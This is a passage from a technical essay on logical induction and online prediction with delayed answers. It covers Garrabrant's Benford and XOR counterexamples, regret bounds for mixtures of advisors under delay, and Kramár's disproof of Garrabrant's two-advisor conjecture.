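The program now knows how the two answers are related. If f(21) is 0, they are the same, and if f(21) is 1, they are opposite. A program that outputs unrelated bits at the two positions risks contradicting itself, in which case at least one of its answers is certainly wrong. A program that copies its old bit, or reverses it when f(21) is 1, gets both right whenever it got the first one right. These are the chances of getting both right:

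| True answers at 2k + 1 and 10^k | Separate guesses | Copying or reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4/27 | 4/9 |
| 0 and 0 | 10/27 | 5/9 |
| 0 and 1 | 5/27 | 5/9 |
| 1 and 0 | 8/27 | 4/9 |

A program that copies is three times as likely to survive as one that doesn't when the answer at 10^k is a 1, and one and a half times as likely when it is a 0. After ten such pairs, the copying programs are ahead by a factor of at least 57. The extra code they need is penalized only once, while their advantage multiplies with each pair, so in the long run nearly every surviving program is one that copies.

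The method's probability at position 10^k is then the chance that a copied or reversed bit is a 1. The old bit was a 1 with probability 4/9, so the method gives 4/9 when f(2k + 1) is 0 and 5/9 when it is 1. It keeps switching between those values and never approaches 1/3. Its average is also wrong, because f(2k + 1) is 0 two-thirds of the time and the average is therefore 13/27, or about 0.48.

### A guess that turns into evidence

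The bit that a program output at position 21 contains no information about f(10^10), because the program chose it by flipping a coin when it could compute neither of the bits involved. Yet the surviving programs treat it as evidence at position 10^10. On learning that f(21) is 0, a sensible reasoner would lower its probability for position 21 from 4/9 to 1/3. The programs can't revise an earlier output, so they make the later one agree with it.

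The standard guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers predictions made when every earlier answer is known. A predictor that knew the true answer at position 21 could combine it with f(21) to get the answer at position 10^10 exactly, so copying would be the right thing to do. But the method has to predict without the answer at position 21, and the copying programs use their own old guess instead.

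*Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, the opening post of a later series, divides the problem into three levels on this basis. At the first level, the predictor can compute every earlier answer before making the next prediction. The post describes this level as almost completely solved. At the second, every answer arrives eventually but may be very late. The post reports that one of the most valuable properties a predictor can have at the first level is provably impossible at the second, and it attributes the extra difficulty mainly to the copying problem. At the third, some answers never arrive, as with mathematical sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved.

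### An objection to the first version

Garrabrant gave an earlier version of the example using the Ackermann numbers A(n). It linked two Benford statements, one about A(n) and one about A(A(n)), through a third, which is true when both numbers begin with a 1 or neither does. Before anyone can compute either digit, the right probability for the linking statement is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. Garrabrant claimed that by the time a program reached the statement about A(A(n)), it would have the first digit of A(n) and would adjust its answer to fit the probability it had given the linking statement.

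A reader commented that this might not work as stated, because the list also contained the statement about A(n) on its own. For each of the two digits, a program could flip a coin with a 30.1% chance of giving 1, then answer the linking statement according to whether the coins agreed. Once the method had computed the first digit of A(n), it would discard every program whose first coin was wrong. The remaining programs could then use their second coin to answer for A(A(n)) without contradicting their earlier answers, and 30.1% of them would answer 1, which is the correct proportion.

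Garrabrant agreed that the step failed. He first replied that the error would probably show up in the linking statements instead. He later proposed to repair the argument by removing the statements about A(n) from the list, keeping only the linking statements and those about A(A(n)). No program is then tested on its guess about A(n), so the method can't weed out wrong guesses. The reader accepted this version but noted that it was still not a proof. The example with f already has this feature, since f(2k + 1) appears only inside the XOR and never as a separate question.

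The failure is well supported, but the argument for it is informal. It assumes that a suitable f exists, and it identifies the programs that will come to dominate without proving that no cleverer kind does better. Garrabrant believed it could be proved in general that any method that scores programs by their correct answers and samples them by score and simplicity must fail the Benford test, but he did not prove this.

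### Attempted repairs

One possible fix is to stop programs from reusing old guesses. Garrabrant proposed an algorithm that starts over at every n. It guesses the first n bits in order, using roughly the same large amount of computation for each, and conditions each guess only on others from the same run. This prevents any guess from depending on earlier ones made with less computation. He thought the algorithm had a reasonable chance of handling the XOR example but had no positive results to report.

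*Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* attributes the failure to an incentive for programs to "double down on past mistakes". Its solution is to test programs only on a very sparse set of positions, so far apart that a program facing one of them has time to compute the true answers at all the earlier ones. The program then has no reason to rely on an old guess. But a program that could recognise the test positions might behave well there and badly everywhere else, so the draft chooses them partly at random, so that no fast program can reliably avoid them. The proof that this method passes the generalized Benford test contains a step that the draft itself marks as wrong.

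A related method fails for another reason. It samples programs that list sentences as true, in any order, and discards any program that contradicts what is already known. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* applies it to a sequence that behaves like a coin landing on "true" 30% of the time. A program that imitates the coin has to match every known flip, and the probability of matching 1,000 flips is about 1 in 10^265. A program that outputs nothing until item 1,001 cannot contradict those flips, and it needs only a few extra bits of code to specify when to start. Programs like this therefore come to outweigh those that predicted the earlier flips, and nothing ensures that their first predictions are accurate. The argument is a sketch, and it leaves open whether programs that make only occasional predictions could fix the method.

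### Statements that are never settled

The algorithm that passes the Benford test has a weakness when some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. To measure the frequency of true sentences in a class, it goes through the sentences in order and stops at the first one it can't settle in time. Skipping unsettled sentences would bias the result. Suppose a class holds 50 true and 50 false sentences, and the true ones have shorter proofs. If the algorithm had settled all 50 true sentences but only 10 of the false ones, it would measure a frequency of 83%. Stopping at the first unsettled sentence avoids this bias, but a single undecidable sentence near the start of a class then stops the count permanently.

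*Benford Test with Gaps* therefore considers patterns in which each sentence looks as if it were randomly made true with probability p, false with probability q, and undecidable otherwise. An algorithm passes the new test if its probabilities on every such pattern approach the interval from p to 1 − q. The lower end counts undecidable sentences as false, and the upper end counts them as true. If each outcome has probability 1/3, any value from 1/3 to 2/3 is acceptable.

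No algorithm can always meet the stricter requirement that would seem more natural, which is to give the frequency among the sentences that have an answer. That frequency is p/(p + q), or 1/2 in this example. The proof uses sentences about the algorithm itself. It takes an algorithm M that is supposed to meet the requirement, and a sequence in which each sentence is true, false or undecidable with probability 1/3 each. It then replaces the nth sentence with "either the original sentence is true, or M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times".

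Suppose first that M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, say 40 times. The added clause is then true for the first 40 sentences and false for the rest. Changing 40 sentences doesn't affect the long-run frequencies, so M's probabilities must converge to 1/2. But then they are below 3/5 infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition.

So M must go below 3/5 infinitely often. The added clause is then true for every n, and running M for long enough proves each case, so no undecidable sentences remain. According to the post, the formerly undecidable sentences become true and the false ones stay false, so M would have to converge to 2/3. But an ordinary "or" makes the false sentences true as well, so the required limit is actually 1. M can't converge to either value, because both are above 3/5 and M keeps going below 3/5.

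This argument doesn't apply to the interval, because M can settle at, say, 0.65 on the original sequence. M then goes below 3/5 only finitely often, so the added clause changes only finitely many sentences and 0.65 remains an acceptable answer. When the post appeared, its author knew of no algorithm that passed even this weaker test.

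## What delay does to learning from past success

When answers arrive on time, a mixture that weights its advisors by past success keeps its total log loss close to that of the best advisor, however long the game lasts. This guarantee fails when answers arrive late, even if there are only two advisors and each gives the same probability every time.

### Why a mixture works when answers are prompt

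A learner starts with a weight of 1/2 on each of two advisors, A and B. Let A(n) be the product of the probabilities that A gave to the first n true answers, and B(n) the same for B, with A(0) = B(0) = 1. Let M(n) = ½A(n) + ½B(n).

1. The learner updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after each answer, so when it predicts item n, A's weight is ½A(n − 1)/M(n − 1), and B's is ½B(n − 1)/M(n − 1).
2. The learner's probability for the true nth answer is the weighted average of the two advisors' probabilities, which works out to M(n)/M(n − 1).
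3. Multiply these probabilities together for all items up to n. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and M(0) = 1, so the product is M(n).
4. M(n) is at least ½A(n). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, the learner's total log loss is at most A's plus ln 2. The same argument works for B.

The learner's regret relative to either advisor therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693, whatever the answers are. The learner that predicted the digits of pi ended with a regret of 0.69. By then almost all its weight was on one advisor, which makes the inequality in step 4 nearly an equality.

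The same steps work for any countable list of advisors. For an advisor with starting weight w, they give the limit −ln w, which Sterkenburg states for Solomonoff induction. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the limit for the hundredth advisor is 69.3. That is large for a short game, but it doesn't grow as the game gets longer, so the badness can't tend to infinity relative to any advisor on the list.

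### Where the proof breaks

Step 2 requires weights computed from every earlier answer. If the learner has only the first k answers, it must use the same weights for every item until the next answer arrives, so the fractions in step 3 no longer cancel.

Suppose one advisor always predicts 1/3 and the other always predicts 2/3. They have equal weights, and the learner has to predict a whole block of items before seeing any of the answers, so it predicts 1/2 each time. If the answers are all 1s, it falls behind the advisor at 2/3 by ln(4/3), or 0.288, per item. If it had seen each answer before predicting the next item, its predictions would have been 0.5, 0.556, 0.6, 0.63 and so on, rising towards 2/3, and it would never have fallen behind by more than 0.693 in total.

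The mixture's probability for the block as a whole is still good. It amounts to a belief that one coin produced all the answers, and that the coin's chance of a 1 is either 1/3 or 2/3. Ten 1s in a row then have a probability of ½(2/3)^10 + ½(1/3)^10, or about 0.0087. The product of ten separate predictions of 1/2 is only 0.00098. These are the log losses on a block of 1s:

| Items in the block | Advisor at 2/3 | Mixture, scored on the block as a whole | Mixture, scored item by item |
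|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.05 | 4.75 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 40.55 | 41.24 | 69.31 |
| 1,000 | 405.47 | 406.16 | 693.15 |

The third column stays within ln 2 of the second, as the proof requires. But the learner's score in the game is the last column, because the learner must give a separate probability for each item. Separate probabilities can't express the belief that the items will probably turn out alike. Picking one of the two advisors at random and following it through the block wouldn't solve this. On a block of 1s, it would raise the learner's expected loss from 0.693 to 0.752 per item.

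The mixture can fail without an adversary. In Garrabrant's two-advisor game, the learner has the answers to items below ln n when it predicts item n. Suppose every answer is a 1. Each new answer halves the weight of the advisor at 1/3 relative to the other, so the learner's predictions approach 2/3 quickly. But the number of predictions it makes before the next answer arrives grows by a factor of about 2.72 each time, so the loss it adds between answers grows by a factor of about 1.36. By the millionth item, its badness relative to the advisor at 2/3 is about 159, and it continues to grow without bound. The ordinary mixture is therefore bad, in Garrabrant's sense, on a sequence of all 1s, and Kramár needed a different kind of learner to disprove the conjecture.

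This failure is mild, since 159 over a million items is 0.00016 per item. The learner can do far worse in an environment with long blocks.

### Interleaved copies

If every answer arrives the same number of rounds late, d, the learner can run d + 1 copies of the mixture and use them in turn. With a delay of two rounds, the first copy predicts items 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second predicts items 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third predicts the rest. Each copy learns only from the answers to its own items, and it receives each answer before its next prediction. The proof for the ordinary game without delays therefore applies to each copy.

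With two equally weighted advisors, each copy's badness is at most ln 2, so the total is at most (d + 1) ln 2. For a delay of 100 rounds, this is about 70, which is negligible over a million items. Although each copy ignores about 99% of the answers at that delay, *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) reports that Weinberger and Ordentlich proved in 2002 that no method has a better worst case, provided the copies are optimal for the ordinary game. The worst case is a sequence that changes only once every d + 1 rounds. A learner has to predict each new answer d + 1 times before seeing it, so any mistake counts d + 1 times.

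Joulani and colleagues extended the method to delays that vary. Their algorithm uses any copy that is not waiting for an answer, and starts a new one if all are waiting. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. If a single copy's regret is at most f(n) over n rounds with prompt answers, the regret with m copies is at most m · f(n/m). The proof adds up the copies' regrets. The total regret is no greater than this sum, because the best single advisor for the whole sequence does no better on any copy's share of it than the best advisor for that share.

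This guarantee can be useful even when individual delays are arbitrarily long. If the delays are independent random numbers with an average of 100, Joulani and colleagues' bound implies that the largest number of answers outstanding at any time in a million rounds averages at most about 203, so a few hundred copies would be enough.

In Garrabrant's game, the number of outstanding answers grows almost as fast as the number of items. At the millionth item, the learner has 13 answers and is waiting for 999,986, so it needs 999,987 copies. Nearly every copy makes one prediction and never learns anything. With that many copies, badness is guaranteed to be at most 693,138. But a learner that always predicted 1/2 could fall behind either advisor by at most about 288,000.

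### Guarantees based on the total delay

How much delay increases regret depends on how the environment produces the answers. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies the regret when an adversary chooses the answers, but only adds to it when the answers are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. In the random case, the answers that have arrived are as informative as those still missing, so the learner mainly has to wait longer to get started. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes a similar difference in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. The regret added by delay grows with the length of the game when an adversary chooses the losses, but depends on the number of missing observations when the losses are random.

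Counting outstanding answers can exaggerate the damage when many answers are late for only a short time. In 2015 Quanrud and Khashabi gave a guarantee based on the total delay D, the number of rounds each answer is late, summed over all T rounds. Their method, a form of gradient descent, keeps a single prediction and uses late answers to move it in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, give the method's regret as at most a constant times √(T + D). This bound holds for any convex loss with a bounded slope, including log loss if predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

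Suppose that in a game of a million rounds, the answers to the first thousand all arrive at the end of round 1,000, and every later answer is prompt. The total delay is 499,500, so √(T + D) is about 1,200. The copying method needs a thousand copies, and if each copy's regret is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds it plays, the corresponding figure is about 31,600. When the delay is fixed, the two methods have guarantees of the same order.

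*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) describes the √(T + D) rate as optimal for convex losses, because older results for fixed delays imply a lower limit of the same order. It also gives a version that can ignore some rounds. This version counts each ignored round as a fixed loss and leaves that round's delay out of the total, which helps if a few answers are extremely late.

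Recent research has also improved the guarantees for exp-concave losses, a class of strongly curved losses that includes log loss and squared loss. Without delay, regret for this class can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gave the first algorithm to keep a logarithmic rate for this class when answers are delayed. Its delay penalty is proportional to the smaller of √D and the maximum delay times ln T. Qiu and colleagues replaced the maximum delay with the largest number of answers outstanding at once, which can be much lower. For example, if only the first answer is late and it arrives at the end, the maximum delay is nearly T, but only one answer is ever outstanding.

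Qiu and colleagues also describe how delay disrupts a different way of weighting advisors. In that method, the learner raises an advisor's weight when the advisor did better than the learner and lowers it when the advisor did worse. These changes leave the total weight the same, but only if the learner applies each answer to the weights that produced the prediction. By the time a late answer arrives, those weights have changed. Their algorithm therefore reserves part of the old weights for each unanswered round and applies the answer to that part when it arrives. If m earlier answers are outstanding, a new round gets a share of 1/(1 + m), and smaller shares weaken the guarantee.

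None of these methods helps a learner in Garrabrant's game. If answers that come after the last round are counted as arriving in that round, the total delay D in a game of T rounds is at most T(T − 1)/2. At a million rounds, Garrabrant's delays already reach more than 99.99% of that maximum. The √(T + D) guarantee is then about 0.71T before constant factors. Because it grows in proportion to T, the learner could still do badly on average forever. The guarantees for curved losses are no better, because the number of outstanding answers is close to T and √D is close to 0.71T. Ignoring rounds doesn't help either, since almost every answer is extremely late.

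A better algorithm could not remove this limit in the worst case. In *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025) give the best achievable regret as √((D + T) ln K), up to constant factors, for a game with K options in which the learner eventually sees every option's loss. They note that regret proportional to T is unavoidable once D is of the order of T². This conclusion applies to the hardest sequences of losses, and a sequence of mathematical facts might be easier.

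### An environment made of repeated coins

Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on unbounded delays shows that regret can be a poor measure even when the environment is random and one advisor gives the correct probabilities. Their environment flips a fair coin to determine one item, a second coin to determine the next ten, a third to determine the next hundred, and so on, so that coin k determines 10^(k−1) items in a row. The learner has to predict all the items for a coin before it sees any of them. By item 1,000,000 it has seen only the first six outcomes, which come from two coins.

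The best prediction for every item is 1/2, because the coins are fair and the learner has no information about the current one. Garrabrant and colleagues use squared loss here, so an advisor that always predicts 1/2 loses exactly 0.25 per item. They compare it with a "gambler" that always gives heads a probability of 1. The gambler loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails, so its expected loss is 0.5 per item, twice the advisor's.

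Even so, the gambler keeps taking the lead. Here are the total losses if the first six coins alternate, starting with tails:

| Coin | Result | Items so far | Loss of the advisor at 1/2 | Loss of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 101 |
| 5 | Tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,101 |
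| 6 | Heads | 111,111 | 27,777.75 | 10,101 |

The latest coin always accounts for at least nine-tenths of the items so far. If it comes up heads, the gambler has lost on at most the other tenth, so its total loss is at most 10% of the number of items, compared with 25% for the advisor at 1/2. If the latest coin comes up tails, the gambler's loss is at least 90%. The gambler is therefore ahead after about half the coins, and its leads keep getting larger.

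A learner that weights advisors by their total loss is easily misled in this environment. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes the standard weighting rule, in which an advisor's weight shrinks exponentially as its loss grows. For squared loss, the exponent can be half the total loss. A learner using this rule that had just received the answers for the fourth coin in the table would give the gambler more than 10^38 times the weight of the advisor at 1/2. Following the gambler on the next coin would double the learner's expected loss. More answers would not fix this, because each new coin outweighs all the evidence from earlier ones.

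Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with computations. A large physics simulation might contain many copies of a chaotic subsystem, all behaving alike. Advisors that made extreme guesses about that subsystem would be right or wrong about all the copies together. It would then be hard to tell an accurate advisor from a lucky one by total loss.

### Why average regret can't go to zero

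Add a second gambler that always gives tails a probability of 1. No learner can then keep its average expected regret close to zero, however it uses the past answers. Let N be the number of items up to the end of coin k:

1. The learner has no information about the coin it is predicting. If it gives heads a probability of p, its expected loss on an item is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which equals 1/4 + (p − 1/2)². This is never below 1/4, so its expected total loss is at least N/4.
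2. One of the two gamblers matches coin k. It loses nothing on that coin's items, so its total loss is at most N/10.
3. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least N/4 − N/10, or 0.15N.

This holds for every learner at the end of every coin, so the average expected regret keeps returning to at least 0.15 and can't converge to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call a forecaster consistent if its average expected regret converges to zero, and they conclude that consistency is too strong a requirement when delays are unbounded.

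The paper also considers a single run. A learner can avoid high regret against both gamblers only if its average prediction leans towards the true result on every coin. The coins are fair, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many times it fails to do so. The paper puts the regret after each such failure at 15% or more of the largest possible loss, but for an arbitrary learner this argument guarantees only 12.5%. A learner that guessed well on all the earlier coins might have lost nothing on them, so its total loss could be as low as a quarter of 0.9N, or 0.225N, while the matching gambler loses at most 0.1N. The smaller figure still rules out average regret that settles at zero.

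The result is consistent with Joulani and colleagues' finding that delay only adds to regret in random environments, because that finding requires each item to be an independent draw. Here, millions of consecutive items can depend on one flip. If a learner has to predict all of them in advance, the block is much like one an adversary chose.

### Giving later losses less weight

Since the last coin dominates the total, an obvious response is to give later items less weight. Garrabrant and colleagues consider multiplying the loss on item n by 1/(10n), so the total weight of a coin's items is a tenth of the sum of 1/n over them. After the first few coins, each coin's items extend about ten times as far as the previous coin's, so this sum is close to ln 10 and each coin has a weight of about 0.23.

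With equal weights, chance eventually stops reversing the ranking. Relative to the advisor that predicts 1/2, the gambler's weighted score improves by about 0.06 with each heads and worsens by about 0.17 with each tails, so the gambler falls behind by about 0.06 per coin on average. By the law of large numbers, the gambler stays behind from some point on, and a learner using these scores can tell that 1/2 is the better prediction.

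But the rule works only because it suits these block lengths. Garrabrant and colleagues' second environment repeats coin k for 10^(10^k) items. The total weight, which is the sum of 1/n, is about 10^k · ln 10 by the end of coin k, ten times the total at the end of the previous coin. The latest coin therefore has about nine-tenths of the total weight again, and the gambler overtakes the advisor at 1/2 after every heads, as it did before the correction.

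Weights that shrink faster, in proportion to 1/(n ln n), would handle this environment too, because each coin would again count about equally. But an environment with still longer blocks would defeat that rule, and no fixed sequence of weights works for every pattern of repetitions. If the weights add up to infinity, an environment can repeat each coin until its items weigh nine times as much as everything before them. If the weights have a finite total, an environment can repeat its first coin until that coin has more than three-quarters of the total. If that coin comes up heads, the gambler then has a lead that no later results can reverse.

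Garrabrant and colleagues object to choosing a suitable rule for each environment in advance, because that would be much like building the right advisor into the learner from the start. A general method has to avoid counting a million predictions as a million pieces of evidence when the learner made them all before seeing any of the answers. Their own algorithm avoids this by scoring only selected predictions.

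## Matching fixed advisors, and where this stops

Garrabrant conjectured that no learner in his delayed game could match both of the constant advisors at 1/3 and 2/3. Kramár disproved this with a short program, which he extended to an infinite list of constant advisors. He then found a pair of changing advisors that no learner can match. He posted these proofs as comments on Garrabrant's problem, and parts of them are informal. LessWrong collects the comments in *All of János Kramár's Comments + Replies*.

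### Why copying an advisor is not enough

Garrabrant had worried that an adversary could lock in a learner that switches once to the leading advisor. Letting the learner switch back doesn't help. Whenever the learner copies the advisor at 2/3, the adversary can make the answer 0, and whenever it copies the advisor at 1/3, the adversary can make the answer 1. Either way, the learner's badness stays the same relative to the advisor it copied and rises by ln 2, or 0.693, relative to the other. If the learner settles on one advisor, its badness relative to the other tends to infinity, and if it keeps switching forever, both badnesses do.

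By this argument, every learner that copies one of the two advisors on each item does badly on some sequence, however it chooses between them and even if it sees each answer immediately. The ordinary mixture avoids this when answers are prompt because it can predict values between 1/3 and 2/3.

### An adversary that always contradicts

The adversary in that argument follows a rule that a reader suggested to Garrabrant, and makes the answer 1 only when the learner's probability is below 1/2. The reader thought this rule would make every learner bad, with both products in Garrabrant's definition shrinking at least as fast as (3/4)^n.

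If the learner always predicts 1/2, all the answers are 0, and the factor of 3/4 is correct for only one of the two products. The learner gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and the advisor at 1/3 gives it 2/3, so that product is multiplied by 3/4 per item. The advisor at 2/3 gives each answer a probability of only 1/3, so the other product grows by a factor of 3/2 per item.

A learner that alternates between predictions just below and just above 1/2 does better than both advisors, because the rule then produces equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Even without an exact balance, predictions close to 1/2 beat both advisors in the long run as long as the share of 1s stays between 41.5% and 58.5%.

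To defeat such a learner, an adversary therefore has to keep the share of 1s away from the middle. But then one advisor does much worse than the other, and a learner following the better one is safe for the moment. Choosing which advisor to follow is hard when the answers arrive so late.

### Leaning slightly, with a limit on losses

Kramár's learner follows one advisor almost exactly, with a very slight shift towards the other. It makes the same prediction for every item in a block, and the blocks grow exponentially. His code numbers the items from 0, and its first five blocks are item 0, item 1, item 2, items 3 to 7, and items 8 to 1,096. The next block ends at an item whose number has 476 digits. At the start of a block, the learner has the answers to all earlier items except those in the previous block. It doesn't use answers that arrive partway through a block until the next block starts.

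After predicting 1/2 for item 0, it begins a phase in which it follows the advisor at 1/3:

1. It predicts 1/3 for a whole block. This can't change its badness relative to the advisor at 1/3, so it knows that badness exactly at the end of the block, although it hasn't seen the block's answers yet.
2. If the badness is zero or less, the phase ends. If it is a positive number b, the learner sets a cap of 2b on its badness for the rest of the phase.
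3. Let g be the gap between the current badness and the cap, and L the length of the next block. The learner predicts 1/3 + g/(3L) for every item in that block.
4. It predicts exactly 1/3 for the block after that, which gives it time to receive the answers to the block on which it leaned.
5. It works out its new badness. If this is still positive, it returns to step 3 with the new gap. Otherwise the phase ends.

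The learner then begins a phase in which it follows the advisor at 2/3 and leans towards 1/3, and it continues to alternate.

The lean is small enough that the learner can't reach the cap, even if it is wrong about every item in the block. Each 0 adds about g/(2L) to the learner's badness relative to the advisor at 1/3, and each 1 subtracts about g/L. A block of all 0s therefore uses up half the gap. If the share of 1s is m, the badness falls by about g(3m − 1)/2, so it rises when m is less than 1/3.

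Suppose the badness is 100, so the cap is 200 and the gap is 100, and the next block has a billion items. The learner leans by only 0.00000003. These are the results for different shares of 1s:

| Share of 1s | Change in badness relative to 1/3 | New gap | Change in badness relative to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | 50 | −693 million |
| 1/3 | 0 | 100 | −231 million |
| 2/5 | −10 | 110 | −139 million |
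| 1/2 | −25 | 125 | 0 |
| 1 | −100 | 200 | +693 million |

The learner acts like a gambler who never bets more than half of their remaining money. The gambler may have a long losing streak but never goes broke, and a long enough winning streak restores the gap.

### Why neither badness tends to infinity

The proof divides the blocks on which the learner leans into those where at least 2/5 of the answers are 1s and those where fewer are. Any threshold between 1/3 and 1/2 would work, because in that range leaning helps the learner and the advisor at 2/3 still does worse than the learner.

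If at least 2/5 of the answers are 1s, the gap grows by about a tenth or more. If fewer are 1s, the learner's badness relative to the advisor at 2/3 falls by at least (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139, per item. On earlier items, that badness rose by at most about 0.693 per item. So a block more than five times as long as everything before it brings the badness below zero, and after the first few blocks, every block is far longer than that.

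If a phase of following the advisor at 1/3 never ends, the fraction of 1s must be below 2/5 in infinitely many of the blocks on which the learner leans. Otherwise, from some point on, the gap would grow by a tenth each time until the badness reached zero, and the phase would end. Each block with so few 1s brings the badness relative to the advisor at 2/3 below zero. That badness may rise sharply on the next block, while answers are pending, but it falls below zero infinitely often. The cap limits the badness relative to the advisor at 1/3, so neither badness tends to infinity.

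The same argument applies, with 0s and 1s exchanged, to a phase in which the learner follows the advisor at 2/3. If every phase ends, the badness relative to each advisor returns to zero or below infinitely often, because that is the condition for ending a phase. The learner is therefore good in every case, and the conjecture is false.

### The posted code and its readers

The posted code mistakenly divides by 2/3 instead of multiplying, so it starts with a lean of 3g/(4L) instead of g/(3L). The loss on a block of 0s would then be 9g/8, which is more than the whole gap. But an inner loop halves the lean until the worst case fits under the cap. Once the blocks are long, this leaves a lean of 3g/(8L), which limits the loss to 9g/16. With 2/5 of the answers equal to 1, the gap grows by 11.25%, so the proof still works.

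A reader with the username TsviBT asked Kramár why the gap grows by a tenth. A reply, which another commenter credited to "Scott", presumably Garrabrant, gave the calculation. The 1s reduce the badness by at least (2/5)g, and the 0s add at most (3/5)(g/2), for a net fall of at least g/10. The calculation approximates ln(1 + x) as x, which is accurate only when the gap is small compared with the length of the block. The commenter who credited Scott explained that this is not a problem, because the learner can predict exactly 1/3 until the blocks are long enough, without doing worse than the advisor that always predicts 1/3.

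Garrabrant replied to Kramár, "I think I believe your claim". He had considered very similar algorithms. The predictions of such an algorithm could converge to 2/3 and still do badly relative to the advisor at 2/3, because the small differences added up to an infinite loss. He had thought that a lean small enough to prevent this would also be too small to get the learner out of a phase in which the other advisor was pulling ahead, but he hadn't checked. Scaling the lean to the remaining gap solves both problems.

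### How badly a good learner can predict

The adversary that always contradicts the learner can't make this learner bad, but it can make the learner predict worse than if it always said 1/2. While the learner follows the advisor at 1/3, all its predictions are below 1/2, so every answer is 1. While it follows the advisor at 2/3, every answer is 0. After item 0, the learner always gives the true answer a probability of about 1/3, so it loses about 1.10 per item. Always predicting 1/2 would lose 0.69 per item.

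The learner is still good by Garrabrant's definition. Suppose it returns to the advisor at 1/3 with a badness of b relative to that advisor. The next block it leans on is all 1s, and with the lean in the posted code this lowers the badness by about 9b/8, to slightly below zero. Before that block, b may be almost as large as 0.693 times the number of items so far. The learner can remove it with a tiny lean only because the next block is exponentially longer than everything before it and the advisor at 1/3 predicts that block just as badly as the learner does.

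The disproof therefore answers Garrabrant's question but doesn't provide a practical learner. If the phases keep ending, the caps can keep growing, and the learner may not recover until an item whose number has hundreds of digits.

### An endless list of constants

Kramár extended the method to any countable list of constant advisors, such as all the fractions between 0 and 1. The list has to repeat each constant infinitely many times, which it can do by going through 1/2, then 1/2 and 1/3, then 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, and so on.

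The learner works through this list, following each constant P in turn. For each P, it sets a cap at twice its badness relative to P. It then goes through the whole list from the beginning, leaning from P towards each other constant R until its badness relative to either P or R is zero or less. If its badness relative to P has reached zero or less, the learner leaves P for now and follows the next constant. If only its badness relative to R has, the learner keeps the same cap and leans from P towards the next constant.

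It can't get stuck on a single R. Any two constants do equally well at some frequency of 1s. This frequency is 1/2 for the constants 1/3 and 2/3, and about 0.27 for 0.1 and 0.5. Kramár's dividing line lies between P and this frequency. If the share of 1s in a long block is on P's side of the line, the badness relative to R falls below zero. If the share is on the other side, the badness relative to P falls by a fixed fraction of the gap, and enough blocks like this bring it to zero.

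The learner is good in both remaining cases. In the first, it follows the same P forever while leaning towards one constant after another. The cap limits its badness relative to P, and its badness relative to every other constant returns to zero or below infinitely often because each constant keeps reappearing on the list. In the second, the learner finishes with each P and moves on, and its badness relative to every constant returns to zero or below infinitely often for the same reason.

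The proof needs two minor corrections. It bounds the badness that could have built up earlier using the largest probability the learner has given to either answer, but it should use the smallest. The error doesn't affect the result, because the blocks eventually become long enough to outweigh any fixed loss per item. The list also can't include 0 or 1 without a change to the program, because a learner that copied an advisor at 1 would suffer infinite loss as soon as an answer was 0 and could never recover.

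### Every constant at once

There are too many numbers between 0 and 1 to put in a list, so the extension doesn't cover all constant advisors. Kramár gave what he called a "handwavy" argument that no learner can match all of them.

Suppose the answers are independent flips of a coin with a probability q of giving 1, where no short program can produce q. At item n, the learner has seen about ln n flips and has to estimate q from them. Laplace's rule, a standard method, predicts (s + 1)/(k + 2) after k flips, s of which gave 1. Kramár assumes that no learner can do much better. The learner's typical error is then √(q(1 − q)/ln n), and it loses slightly more per item than an advisor that always predicts q.

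He put this extra loss at about 1/ln n per item. A second-order expansion of the log loss gives half as much, 1/(2 ln n), which leads to the same conclusion. The total extra loss is about n/(2 ln n), or 36,000 at the millionth item. Chance could reduce this total, but only by an amount that grows about as fast as √(n ln ln n), which is a few thousand at most at that point. The badness relative to q therefore tends to infinity.

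This is compatible with the result for lists, because a learner can do well relative to every fraction and still do badly relative to q if q isn't a fraction. On this sequence, each fraction loses a fixed extra amount per item because it differs from q, whereas the extra loss per item of a learner using Laplace's rule shrinks towards zero. The learner's total loss therefore eventually falls below that of any given fraction, but it stays above q's.

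Matching every constant would be impossible even without the delay. With prompt answers, a learner using Laplace's rule would have n flips to learn from instead of ln n, and its extra loss would be about 1/(2n) per item. The total would still grow without limit, but after a million items it would be only about 7, compared with 36,000 with the delay.

The weakest step is the assumption that no algorithm can do much better than Laplace's rule. This is true on average if q is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, because Laplace's rule is then the best prediction from the known flips. Kramár's comment doesn't prove it for a particular q.

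### Two advisors that converge

Garrabrant also asked whether the method would work with three advisors that could change their predictions. Kramár at first didn't know whether it would work even with two. He then found a pair that defeats every learner:

A₁(n) = 1/2 − 1/(n + 3)

A₂(n) = 1/2 + 1/(n + 3)

The two advisors' predictions start at 1/6 and 5/6, reach 0.4 and 0.6 at item 7, and differ by only about two millionths at the millionth item. These advisors are harder to match than the ones at 1/3 and 2/3, which may seem odd given how similar their predictions become.

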